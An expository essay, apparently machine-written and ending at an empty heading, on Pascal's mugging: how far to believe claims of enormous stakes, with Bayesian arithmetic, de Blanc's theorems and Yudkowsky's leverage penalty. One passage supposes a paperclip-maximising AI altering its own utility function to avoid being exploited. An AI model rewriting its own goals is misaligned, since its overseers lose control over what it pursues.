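# How much to believe claims of enormous stakes from sources that may be lying

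## What does it mean to be told that a great deal is at stake?

A stake claim is an assertion that a stated amount of value depends on how the hearer responds. Fundraisers make stake claims when they tell a donor how many lives a gift would save. Blackmailers make them too, as does an engineer who warns that a dam will burst unless someone lowers the water tonight. The person who makes the claim is the sender, and the person who must decide what to believe and do is the receiver. The receiver often cannot check the claim in the time available, and the sender may be lying.

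Philosophers call the extreme form of this situation Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises or threatens an outcome so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to require paying him. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should live as if God exists because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The mugger's stakes are finite, so, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out, the puzzle is separate from the known paradoxes of infinity.

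### Two muggings

The best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three-page dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley, then discovers that he has left his gun at home. He instead offers to repay Pascal double the contents of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines this offer and then an offer of ten times the contents. When asked how likely the mugger is to keep his word, Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal declines again. He might believe there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving 100 livres for his 10, but he thinks the chance of receiving 20,000 is much lower, because he doubts the man owns that much. His trust shrinks as the promise grows, and Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observes that the mugger does not object to this.

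Instead, the mugger offers days of happy life, saying he has magic powers that can grant any finite number of them. Pascal has already admitted that he values happy days in proportion to their number, without limit, and that he is not averse to risk and does not discount the future. Pressed for a figure, he puts the probability that the man has magic powers at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that he has them and will also keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would break even. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which leaves an expected surplus of nearly 100 days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

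Pascal commits himself to a probability for "any promise" before he has heard the promise. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that Pascal should revise the figure once he hears the amount. The post itself argues that belief should depend on whether the magic exists and hardly at all on the amount, because the same magic would produce a large reward or a small one. Much of the later argument about the mugging is about how far the amount should affect belief.

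Bostrom credits the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. In Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our world, which he says is a computer simulation, to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very fast growth. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3, which has one arrow fewer than the mugger's number, is already a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three and so on) 7.6 trillion layers high.

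Yudkowsky set the problem for a machine that weighs hypotheses by their simplicity. In Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, each hypothesis is a computer program, and its prior probability halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. Describing a wizard from outside the simulation takes many bits, so the prior probability that he exists is minute. But 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, and another arrow adds almost nothing to the length, so the stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky gives the example of a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3. A person would conclude that the mugger just wants five dollars, but an AI that ran on this arithmetic would have no separate sense of the absurd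 to overrule it. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory answer and ended by asking philosophers for one.

### From a report to an expected gain

Pascal reasons by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. If utility is measured in lives, a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected utility of 5 lives. The encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to it.

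The probabilities in the average are credences. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a proposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual rule for changing it: on learning something, drop every possibility that the new evidence excludes and scale up the rest until they again sum to one. For a single claim, true or false, the odds form of Bayes' rule is the handiest version. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* puts it like this:

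posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are how probable the claim is relative to its denial before the report arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence affects the comparison between two hypotheses only through this ratio, so an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence because only a very large ratio can offset a very small prior.

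Suppose a stranger tells a woman that 1,000 lives depend on her sending him $100. Before he spoke, she thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that a stranger would be in such a position. She thinks he is 20 times more likely to say this if it is true than if it is false. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 999,999 by 20 gives odds of about 1 to 50,000 that his claim is true.

Suppose that, out of two million strangers, two really do have 1,000 lives depending on $100, and one of those two says so. If one in forty of the others falsely tells the same story, there are about 50,000 false reports and one true one, and the woman cannot tell which kind she has heard.

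Her expected gain from paying is 1,000 lives times 1/50,000, or 0.02 lives, which is $5,000 for each life she can expect to save. If the stranger says a million lives instead and her credence stays at 1 in 50,000, the expected gain is 20 lives, at $5 each. Changing one word has made his appeal a thousand times more attractive. For the gain to stay at 0.02 lives, her credence would have to drop to 1 in 50 million, and the formula doesn't make it drop. Her credence can fall only if she gives a lower prior to the million-life story or a lower likelihood ratio to hearing it, so the expected gain depends on how fast those two fall as the number rises.

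The calculation also assumes that paying the mugger makes the deaths less likely. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing should make them more likely rather than less, since a being with such powers might do anything. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. This is weak evidence, but it is enough to create Yudkowsky's problem, because 3^^^^3 multiplies any difference between the probability that paying prevents the deaths and the probability that it causes them.

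### The sender picks the number

People often take long shots. A single vote has a tiny chance of deciding a large election, and the EA Forum entry mentions voting as a case that few people would class with Pascal's mugging. Voting differs from the mugging in where the number comes from.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, gives Pascal a friend, Arnauld, who has heard of a gang of muggers. They ask each victim for his utility function and how probable he thinks it is that they are honest, then promise whatever makes the deal look good. If Pascal's credence is p, a mugger can promise 1.5/p happy days, so the expected return on a wallet worth one day is 1.5 days for any p. If Pascal becomes ten times more sceptical, the mugger promises ten times as much. A lottery prize, by contrast, doesn't grow with the buyer's doubt, so someone who cuts her estimate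 of her chance of winning to a tenth should pay only a tenth as much for a ticket.

Russell's Arnauld compares the gang with well-meaning donors who must choose between mosquito nets and a speculative machine that would help far more people if it worked. The donors may estimate badly, and Russell thinks there is reason to expect them to overestimate very small probabilities, but nobody is adjusting the payoff to suit their estimates. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, goes further and constructs a mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday acts might affect it. This argument may be as troubling for expected utility theory as Bostrom's, but it depends much less on whether the mugger is honest.

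When someone claims that a great deal is at stake and offers no evidence, whether to believe him depends almost entirely on his honesty, and he has a motive to lie because he gets the $100. One of Yudkowsky's commenters doubted that we should presume someone is truthful when his incentive to lie is so obvious, and added that even a man who really could kill a multitude if he weren't given five dollars would do better to exaggerate his powers and ask for six or ten. Another commenter, picturing a liar who invents the number rather than one who exaggerates a real power, replied that such a liar can pick any number, and that he would gain little by inflating one like 3^^^3.

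### Error, exaggeration and fabrication

Someone who makes a false claim about what is at stake may be mistaken, perhaps because he misread a chart or believed someone else's lie. He may also have exaggerated a real stake or made the whole thing up. These cases call for different treatment, since only the mistaken sender has no wish to mislead, and a sender who exaggerates still has something real to report.

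Bayes' rule can handle this variety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a form of the rule for several rival hypotheses, in which one works out the odds of each rival against the claim and adds them up. For the woman with the $100, all 50,000 false reports go into the sum that makes the literal claim improbable. But they do not all make her payment worthless, and the figure of 0.02 lives is correct only if they all do. If one false report in a hundred exaggerates a real case in which two lives depend on the money, those 500 cases involve 1,000 lives, as many as the one report that is literally true, and her expected gain doubles to 0.04 lives. (These proportions are invented for illustration.) The added 0.02 depends on how many lives are really at stake behind the exaggerations, so it does not grow when the stranger says a million instead of a thousand.

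Bostrom's mugger offers a benefit that Pascal would otherwise go without, whereas Yudkowsky's mugger threatens a harm that he himself will cause, and he has a reason to threaten only if he expects some people to pay. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* concludes that committing in advance to ignore all blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides solves the problem of the threat but not that of the offer. The engineer at the dam makes neither a threat nor an offer. He reports a danger that a policy of ignoring it will not remove, and a receiver who cannot tell his warning from a disguised threat gets little help from a rule against blackmail.

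### Three questions

The muggings combine three questions that a receiver can answer separately: how probable the claim is, what to do at that probability, and whether to be someone who responds to such claims at all. Branwen (2009), in *Notes on Pascal's mugging*, already separates the first two, treating the mugging as both a flaw in how the agent forms beliefs and a problem about acting on improbable but enormous payoffs.

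A person can be sure that her credence of 1 in 50,000 is correct and still wonder whether expected value is the right guide at such odds. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes stochastic dominance instead. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better one. Tarsney shows that for someone already very uncertain how much value the world will contain, this rule can recover most of the sensible advice of expected value without requiring bets whose advantage rests on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme payoffs. If he is right, Pascal may refuse to hand over his wallet without lowering his credence in the mugger's claim. The woman would still need to decide whether to believe the stranger, and the answer would matter much more to her if her credence were 1 in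 50 rather than 1 in 50,000.

The question of what sort of person to be arises because giving in to one mugger can attract others. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that if very unlikely threats could govern his decisions, anyone could manipulate him with a few unfounded assertions about big numbers, and word would get around. Paying five dollars once costs little, but a reputation for paying could cost much more. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) applies the same idea to a machine that wants only paperclips. A stranger threatens to eradicate paperclips throughout an infinitely large universe, and a credence of one in a trillion is enough to make the machine give in. If the machine foresaw this, it might want to alter its utility function so that giving in would no longer maximise it.

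Short of such surgery, one can plan ahead. Russell's Pascal supposes that half the muggers he might meet deserve a credence of 10^-16, that the other half deserve 10^-20, and that he is hopeless at telling them apart. Whichever kind he thinks he has met, the probability that the mugger is honest is then the average, about 5 × 10^-17. Suppose a mugger who seems to be the more credible kind offers 1.5 × 10^16 days for a wallet worth one day. In the alley, Pascal will value the offer at an expected 1.5 days. Judged beforehand, it is worth only about 0.75 days, so he should plan to refuse it even though he knows he will find it attractive at the time.

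The protection is limited. An offer that seemed worth 100 days would still be worth about 50, and Pascal should plan to accept it. A mugger who seems to be the less credible kind has to promise 1.5 × 10^20 days to reach the same apparent return, and that promise, judged beforehand, is worth more than 7,500 days. Pascal ends up planning to turn away muggers who seem unusually honest and pay those who seem unusually shady. Arnauld admits that he is not completely reassured.

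## How fast must belief fall as the claimed stake grows?

Russell's Pascal gives each kind of mugger a fixed credence regardless of what the mugger promises, so a mugger can always persuade him by promising enough. Lowering his credence fast enough as the promise grows might protect him.

If the claimed stake is S, and p(S) is the receiver's credence, after hearing the claim, that paying will secure S, then her expected gain from paying is S × p(S). In the earlier example, a stranger said that 1,000 lives depended on $100, and a credence of 1 in 50,000 made paying worth 0.02 lives. If the woman could instead give the $100 to a charity that saves one life per $1,000, paying the stranger would be better only if it saved more than 0.1 lives in expectation. The table shows the expected number of lives saved by paying him if he names a larger number and her credence falls at one of three rates.

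| Her credence is inversely proportional to | 1,000 lives claimed | 100,000 lives claimed | 10 million lives claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the square root of S | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| S | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| the square of S | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |

If her credence falls more slowly than 1/S, so that S × p(S) grows without limit, the stranger can always name a number large enough that she pays. Even if her credence were inversely proportional to S^0.99, he could make his offer ten times as attractive by multiplying his number by 10^100, which takes only a few words. If her credence is exactly proportional to 1/S, every claim is worth the same to her, so she accepts them all if that worth is above 0.1 lives and rejects them all otherwise. If her credence falls faster than 1/S, larger claims are worth less to her, so a stranger who wants the money should name a small number.

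### Splitting an offer

Branwen argues that credence should fall exactly in proportion to the stake, because a mugger could exploit any other rate. If credence falls more slowly, the mugger raises his offer. If it falls faster, he splits the offer up, asking for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once and promising a reward each time that is small enough to believe. Branwen holds that an agent whose credence falls proportionally would treat the split offer and the whole one alike.

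This doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Suppose the victim's credence in a promise of S dollars is 0.05/S, so every promise has an expected value of five cents. He won't pay $20 for one promise, but he will pay a penny, and after 2,000 such deals he has spent $20. If he judges each promise alone, splitting a large promise into smaller ones leaves the total expected value unchanged only if he believes large and small promises equally. But then the mugger can get him to pay any price by promising enough.

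Branwen also describes the proportional agent as comparing the reward with the price, and therefore accepting every mugging or none. Splitting a mugging doesn't change the ratio of reward to price, so this agent is consistent. But an agent whose credence depends on that ratio in any other way is also consistent, so the argument is no reason to prefer the proportional rate.

Splitting a large promise into small ones works only on a victim who judges each offer separately, without adding up the promises or learning from earlier offers. Bostrom's Pascal doubted that a stranger had 20,000 livres, and the stranger would need the same sum to keep 200 promises of 100 livres each. If Pascal applies his doubt to the total, he gains nothing by accepting the smaller offers. He can also wait for the first repayment before handing over more money. Branwen replies that a disappointed victim who halves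 his trust will still accept offers half the size, but this again assumes that he judges each offer separately. Combining small promises into a large one doesn't help the mugger either, since it only lowers the credence of anyone who doubts large promises more. Splitting is therefore no objection to a steep decline in belief, but S must be the total of everything the sender promises.

### Who names a number first

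Baumann compares the mugging to what he calls the Very Simple Game, in which two people each name a number and the higher number wins, so neither wants to go first. In an equivalent version, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal to go first by having him state a probability (1/n) before the mugger names the reward (m).

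Baumann objects that the probability Pascal gives for the man keeping his promise should depend on what the man promises. *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification*, a LessWrong post, makes the same point in logical form. The mugger claims that for every probability there is a stake large enough to outweigh it. According to the post, the probability should be a function of the stake, so it cannot be fixed before the stake is known.

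This removes the trick, but Pascal may still have to hand over his wallet. The mugger now has to find a promised payoff S for which S × p(S) exceeds the value of the wallet, and whether one exists depends on how fast Pascal's credence p(S) falls as S grows. Pascal has a problem if he gives any positive credence to the hypothesis that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises. Before the mugger speaks, Pascal's credence that he would keep any particular promise must be at least that high, however large the promise, so it falls more slowly than 1/S.

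Branwen argues that such a floor is impossible, because infinitely many offers cannot all have at least some fixed probability. That is true when only one of the outcomes can happen. But a man with unlimited powers could keep every promise he might make, so Pascal's credences in the different promises do not have to add up to 1. Pascal can remove the floor by giving unlimited powers a probability of zero, but then no evidence could ever convince him that the man has them. To remove it any other way, he has to treat hearing an enormous promise as evidence against the man.

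### Pascal's function and the mugger's Boss

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who refuses to go first. The mugger agrees and asks for a rule instead of a number: how likely is he to deliver x days of bliss, for each x? Pascal answers with a reciprocal function:

p(x) = 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

The probability that the mugger delivers is about one in a billion for a promise of a single day, and for large promises it is inversely proportional to the number of days promised. The expected reward is less than a millionth of a day, however many days the mugger promises.

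To value the deal before he hears the promise, Pascal also has to guess what the mugger will say. He gives a promise of x days a probability of 1/2^x. His expected reward, summed over every possible promise, is about 2 × 10^-9 days, so he keeps his wallet. (Hiller and Hasan print 1 × 10^-9, which leads to the same decision.)

The mugger then introduces his Boss. If he offers x days, she will have 2^x others like him silently promise Pascal the same x days, and each of them is at least as likely to deliver as he is. The factor of 2^x cancels the 1/2^x in Pascal's guess, leaving the sum of x / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)) over every x. For large x each term is close to a millionth of a day, and there are infinitely many terms, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal puts the chance that the story about the others is true at one in 1,000 quadrillion, but the sum still grows without limit when divided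 by 1,000 quadrillion.

The Boss has split the offer into a huge number of promises without changing Pascal's credence in each one. The total on offer is now x × 2^x days, but his credence falls only in proportion to x, which is roughly the logarithm of the total.

Pascal recalls the St Petersburg game, in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays 2^n rubles for n heads. Each possible number of heads adds half a ruble to the expected prize, so the total is infinite. Pascal paid a million rubles to play and won four. The mugger says his offer is harder to escape, because the casino had to supply a coin and show that it had some money, whereas anyone can meet or imagine a mugger at any time.

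Pascal next changes his function, putting 2^x in place of x:

p(x) = 1 / (10^6 × (2^x + 1,000))

The sum now converges, and comes to only about 5 × 10^-8 days even if Pascal fully believes the Boss's story. But this is an average over all the promises the mugger might make, and it is small partly because Pascal thinks large promises unlikely. Once the mugger has named x, the promises of all 2^x promisers are together worth about x/10^6 days if the story is true. If Pascal's credence in the story is 10^-18, a promise of 10^25 days from each promiser gives him an expected 10 days in total, and he should pay. His credence still falls slightly more slowly than 1/S, where S is the total number of days promised, x × 2^x. Putting 4^x in the function would protect him from this Boss, but the mugger could invent a more powerful one.

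The mugger calls the new function ad hoc, since Pascal was content with the old one until it implied that he should pay. Pascal admits that, apart from wanting the sum to converge, he has no clear idea what the function should be. He sees four ways to respond, all bad. If he accepts a floor on his credence, he has to pay. If his credence falls in proportion to the reward, he faces something like the St Petersburg paradox again. He could keep making the function steeper whenever the mugger adds to his story, but he has no independent reason to. And if he refuses to give any function, he will wonder why he should give probabilities for anything else.

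This charge is partly unfair. Pascal chose the first function for one man acting alone, and the Boss changes what is on offer, so Pascal has reason to reconsider. But he picks the new function because it lets him keep his wallet, and his wish to keep it is not evidence about whether the mugger is honest. He needs a reason based on muggers themselves, such as which people make enormous promises and why.

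A very steep function also has a drawback, because it can lead a listener to dismiss strong evidence. *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky's 2013 follow-up to his original post, imagines a shabby stranger who offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars. A listener whose credence starts below one in that number should apparently still disbelieve him even after the stranger snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears.

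### Short names for huge numbers

*Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, another LessWrong post, gives a reason for a steep decline that doesn't depend on wanting to keep the wallet. A person's prior probabilities for stakes of exactly 1, 2, 3 and so on cannot add up to more than 1. If they fall steadily as the stake S grows, they have to fall faster than 1/S, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit. Hearing the threat can raise these probabilities only by a limited factor, which the post puts at a few billion at most if only one person in the world came up with such a threat. Anyone whose prior falls so slowly that this increase would justify handing over the wallet should already be giving money to strangers who haven't threatened anybody.

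The argument needs the probabilities to fall steadily. They don't under a complexity penalty such as Solomonoff induction's, which halves the prior with each extra bit of program length. The penalty is roughly steep enough for most numbers, since specifying a typical number of size S takes about as many bits as S has binary digits, which makes the penalty about 1/S. But some huge numbers have short descriptions, and a mugger can choose one of them. Branwen mentions a 475-byte program by Fabrice Bellard that computes the prime 2^6,972,593 − 1, which has more than two million digits. The program's 3,800 bits reduce the prior by a factor of 2^3,800, while the number is larger than 2^3,800 by a factor of about 2^6,968,793. Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 is far larger still and needs less code.

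Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses for the time and memory they would take to compute, which would rule out 3^^^^3 victims. He doubted that such a penalty was true, because it would also favour the hypothesis that galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less memory to simulate than real galaxies. Branwen suggests that 3^^^^3 has a short description only in our notation, and that its description would be as long as the number itself when averaged over all possible languages. He offers this as an intuition, without a proof. But any general-purpose programming language can express 3^^^^3 briefly once it contains a definition of the arrows.

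Nor does it help to make the complexity penalty steeper, as de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). He considers an agent facing an unknown environment, which he represents as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent supplies an input and cares about the output. His theorem has three conditions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the finitely many outputs it has seen.
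- Some positive computable function of a hypothesis's place in a list of programs sets a lower limit on its probability.
- The agent's utility function is always at least as large, in absolute value, as some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of any input the agent hasn't tried does not converge.

The proof uses the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for the given input. As j increases, this output exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc converts the programs responsible into hypotheses that fit the agent's data and whose utility is at least as large as their output. The second condition prevents the probabilities of these hypotheses from shrinking faster than some computable rate, so infinitely many of them add a term of size 1 or more to the sum, which therefore cannot converge. A computable utility function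 therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The second condition allows any computable penalty on a program's place in the list, however steep. It excludes a rule that cuts each hypothesis's probability in proportion to its payoff, as a leverage penalty roughly does, because no computable function sets a lower limit on the resulting probabilities.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that chooses a policy for an endless series of actions and perceptions. If its utility is unbounded in both directions, in a way a computer could detect, every policy has an undefined expected utility. De Blanc lists four ways out. The agent's utility could depend on something besides its perceptions, or be uncomputable. The agent could rule out some computable environments. Or its utility could be bounded, which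 he thinks may be the simplest approach. Branwen objects that an agent with a high bound is still open to mugging, while one that reaches a low bound has no reason to do anything further.

De Blanc's theorem gives Pascal no reason to pay. If every policy has an undefined expected utility, paying is no better than refusing, and the agent had this problem before it met the mugger. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded from gambles with infinite expectations that unbounded utilities are irrational, while others keep unbounded utilities and rank such gambles without assigning them numerical expected values.

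### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan want to keep classical decision theory, so they consider what Pascal might gain by refusing. In their version of the story, a stranger suggests that one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he declined. Pascal had left this possibility out of his calculation only because nobody had mentioned it. Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" reply, after the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. On this reply, Pascal may disregard a remote reward for paying when he notices an equally likely and equally large reward for refusing.

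This does not justify ignoring small probabilities in general. Their Pascal still counts the slight risk that a frivolous drive will worsen climate change, because it is more likely to do harm than good. He also steps away from the mugger in case the man hits him, because standing still offers no comparable protection.

Yudkowsky had already rejected cancellation in his 2007 post. He argued that it is easy to say rival gods cancel out when the rewards are infinite, because all infinities look the same size. Finite rewards cancel only if their probabilities match too. Suppose paying has a 10^-16 probability of bringing the reward, and the wallet is worth one happy day. If the mugger promises 10^18 days, keeping the wallet is justified only if the probability that refusing brings the same reward is within 1 per cent of 10^-16. If he promises 10^30 days, the two probabilities have to match to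 one part in 100 trillion.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters observed that typing QWERTYUIOP might, for all he knew, cause immense suffering in another universe. He types it anyway because he has no more reason to think it would cause suffering than prevent it. Those two possibilities plausibly cancel out, but the mugger's statement is at least slight evidence that his claim is true.

Hiller and Hasan answer that a being with such powers would hardly bother with Pascal's wallet. An ordinary man is far more likely to attempt the mugging, so the attempt is evidence against the powers. This seems right, but it only makes the powers less probable. If the man does have them, he may still be more inclined to reward payment than refusal. Hiller and Hasan say Pascal has no reason to assign a greater total to either side, but that doesn't give him a reason to think the two totals agree to one part in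 100 trillion.

Pairing off the possibilities has another problem if there are infinitely many of them. A commenter under *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* pointed out that a sum of ever larger positive and negative terms need not converge, and that adding them in a different order can change the result. If every reward for paying is matched with an equal reward for refusing, the total is zero. But with infinitely many of each, one could instead count two rewards for paying for every reward for refusing without running out of either, and the total can then grow without limit. Hiller and Hasan would have to show why their pairing is the right one.

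### Stakes that outrank everything else

Some moral views place one value strictly above others, which philosophers call lexical priority. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) gives the example that nobody should sacrifice a person's life for the trivial pleasures of others, however many would benefit. Suppose a sender claims that such a value is at stake, and the receiver ranks her options first by their chance of securing it, considering anything else only to break a tie. Then she will pay if paying gives even a slightly higher chance of securing it than refusing does.

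No rate of decline in credence can protect the receiver when no finite number is large enough to represent the stake, because the 1/S condition works by offsetting a larger number with a smaller credence. *Evaluating the Infinite* gives a numerical counterpart, in which a probability p of an infinite value kω, where ω is an infinite number, has the expected value pkω. This is infinite for every positive p and increases with p. The sender only has to name a value of this kind, without citing a large number, and the receiver can keep her money only if her credence in him is exactly zero or other possibilities at least cancel the expected value of his claim.

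Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that theories with this structure risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when applied to uncertain outcomes. If the receiver applies the priority only when she is certain, it will almost never apply. If she applies it at any positive probability, every mugger can invoke it. If she ignores chances below one in a million, she will ignore each of 20 separate steps that carry a chance of one in two million, although together they carry a chance of about one in 100,000. *Moral priorities under risk* maintains that lexical theories can nevertheless give satisfactory guidance. To protect her from muggers, that guidance would have to specify when she may ignore a positive probability.

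## Does a penalty on having great influence answer the mugger?

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal could give no reason for his steeper function except that he wanted to keep his wallet. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a better reason in 2007, in reply to Yudkowsky's original post. Hardly anyone ever gets to decide the fate of a vast number of people, so a person who appears to be in that position should start by doubting it, and doubt it more the larger the number. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky develops this into a "leverage penalty", a prior probability that falls in proportion to the number of others whose fate one person supposedly controls.

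### Counting the people in charge

Imagine a town of 10,000 people in which each resident's life depends on exactly one lifeguard, who also lives there. At most ten lifeguards can look after 1,000 people each, so a resident picked at random has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of them. At most two can look after 5,000 each, which makes the chance at most 1 in 5,000. A bigger town could have more of these lifeguards, but the maximum chances would be the same.

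Yudkowsky counts in a similar way but allows for shared responsibility. He calls a person solely responsible for an event if the chain of causes runs through no more than ten people's decisions, so an event can have at most ten such people. He defines a person's fate as an outcome so final that at most ten decisions of similar weight can settle it. At most 100 people can therefore decide any one person's fate, so a population of N people contains at most 100N pairings of a decider with a person affected. Anyone who decides the fates of X others is the decider in X pairings, so at most 100N/X people can do that, and a randomly chosen person's chance of being one of them is at most 100/X. Both limits of ten are arbitrary, and changing them would change the 100 but not the division by X.

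The leverage penalty depends on how large X is, whereas a complexity penalty depends on the length of X's shortest description and is therefore small for 3^^^^3. The leverage penalty doesn't make large populations improbable. The universe may well contain 3^^^^3 people, but if it does, almost none of them can determine what happens to the rest.

### What an early human can believe

A very low prior need not prevent belief. Yudkowsky's example is the human species. About 10^11 people have lived so far, each for about a century at most. The galaxies their descendants could reach contain about 10^80 atoms, which he supposes, very loosely, could support 10^80 centuries of life. If so, the 10^11 early humans decide whether those later lives happen. Allowing ten decisions for each fate, the prior probability of being one of the early humans is 10 × 10^11 / 10^80, or 10^-68.

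One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 226 bits multiply them by about 10^68 and make them roughly even. The eyes send the brain about a megabit per second. Yudkowsky argues that looking around a room should provide enough evidence, because if things are as they seem, only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries contain anyone who sees such a room.

Although the sight of the room supplies a megabit of data, it is strong evidence only if hardly any of the later people could have the same experience. Yudkowsky considers that they might simulate their ancestors, so that the experience occurs 10^20 times in simulations for every time in the original world. He accepts that this would reduce an early human's influence, though a great deal might remain. A 10^-20 chance of affecting 10^80 centuries of life still has an expected value of 10^60 centuries.

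Someone might claim to be special even among early humans, as one of perhaps 10,000 people who contribute most to saving the species from extinction. This is less probable by a further factor of 10^7, which adds about 23 bits to the 226 for being an early human. Most of the improbability therefore comes from being an early human, which hardly anyone doubts. For this reason, Yudkowsky denies that the penalty is a rule of modesty. It requires only that a person's evidence be at least as rare as the position she thinks she is in.

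### The sky opens

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a shabby stranger says that he runs our world as a simulation and offers to save a googolplex (10^(10^100)) lives for five dollars. His listener applies the penalty and refuses, and still refuses after a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. The stranger asks whether he would have to rearrange the planets and let observatories confirm it. The listener replies that he can believe the stranger runs the world, but that nothing could convince him the stranger will save a googolplex people. Yudkowsky calls such a person a Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels.

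The listener's arithmetic is correct. To bring a prior of one in a googolplex to even odds, he would need about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky puts the largest likelihood ratio a human could ever experience at 10^(10^26), assuming a century of sensory data at a megabit per second and at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. That estimate is generous, since those assumptions give only about 10^(4 × 10^16). Whatever the listener sees, it is more likely that his neurons have rearranged themselves by chance to fake the evidence than that the claim is true.

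A few days later the listener is at work in a physics institute when a colleague brings him a theory of dark energy. Her equations are simple and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. But they imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, who will never exist if we destroy ourselves first. People alive today would then have enormous influence, so the listener concludes that the equations must be wrong. His colleague suggests that everything she does might somehow have no net effect on the future. He replies that only about 100 billion people will have lived before the future is settled, so each must have at least roughly a ten-trillionth of the influence over it.

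The physicist's refusal is more worrying than the one in the alley, because nobody is trying to get money out of him. But he may have drawn the wrong conclusion, since the counting argument limits how many people can be in control and gives no reason to doubt equations about dark energy. He could accept the equations and doubt instead that he is one of the early humans on whom everything depends. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the mugger, that if a googolplex people exist, some of them may be hallucinating an alley like this one by chance. This lets the physicist keep the equations, but he then has to conclude that he is probably deluded whenever a good theory makes the future large enough.

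### Paying a man you are sure is lying

The penalty does not in fact imply that the listener should refuse. Suppose the woman with $100 gives a prior of 0.001/S to the claim that S lives depend on her payment, which matches her one-in-a-million prior for 1,000 lives. If what she sees and hears has a likelihood ratio of L, and the claim is still improbable afterwards, her expected gain from paying is

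S × (0.001/S) × L = 0.001 × L lives

The stake cancels out, so with a likelihood ratio of 20 she can expect to save 0.02 lives by paying the stranger, whether he says he could save a thousand, a million or 3^^^^3. The charity would save 0.1 lives with her $100, so she should pay him only if his evidence has a likelihood ratio above 100.

The listener in the alley can reason the same way. Yudkowsky has a mugger offer 3^^^3 lives and gives the torn sky a likelihood ratio of at least a billion. The listener's credence rises from 1/3^^^3 to at least 10^9/3^^^3, so his expected gain is at least a billion lives. He hands over the five dollars while insisting that the man is lying. His expected gain would be the same if the mugger had offered 3^^^4 lives.

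Yudkowsky finds paying less stupid than refusing but a bit too clever, and he is nervous about doing it at such odds. A side bet shows why paying is odd. Suppose the mugger adds that, if he is telling the truth, a certain outsider will win tomorrow's horse race. Most people who had just watched the sky tear open would think that horse a little more likely to win. The listener would pay the mugger but ignore the tip, because a credence of 10^9/3^^^3 is effectively zero for any purpose that doesn't involve 3^^^3 lives.

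### Changing the prior

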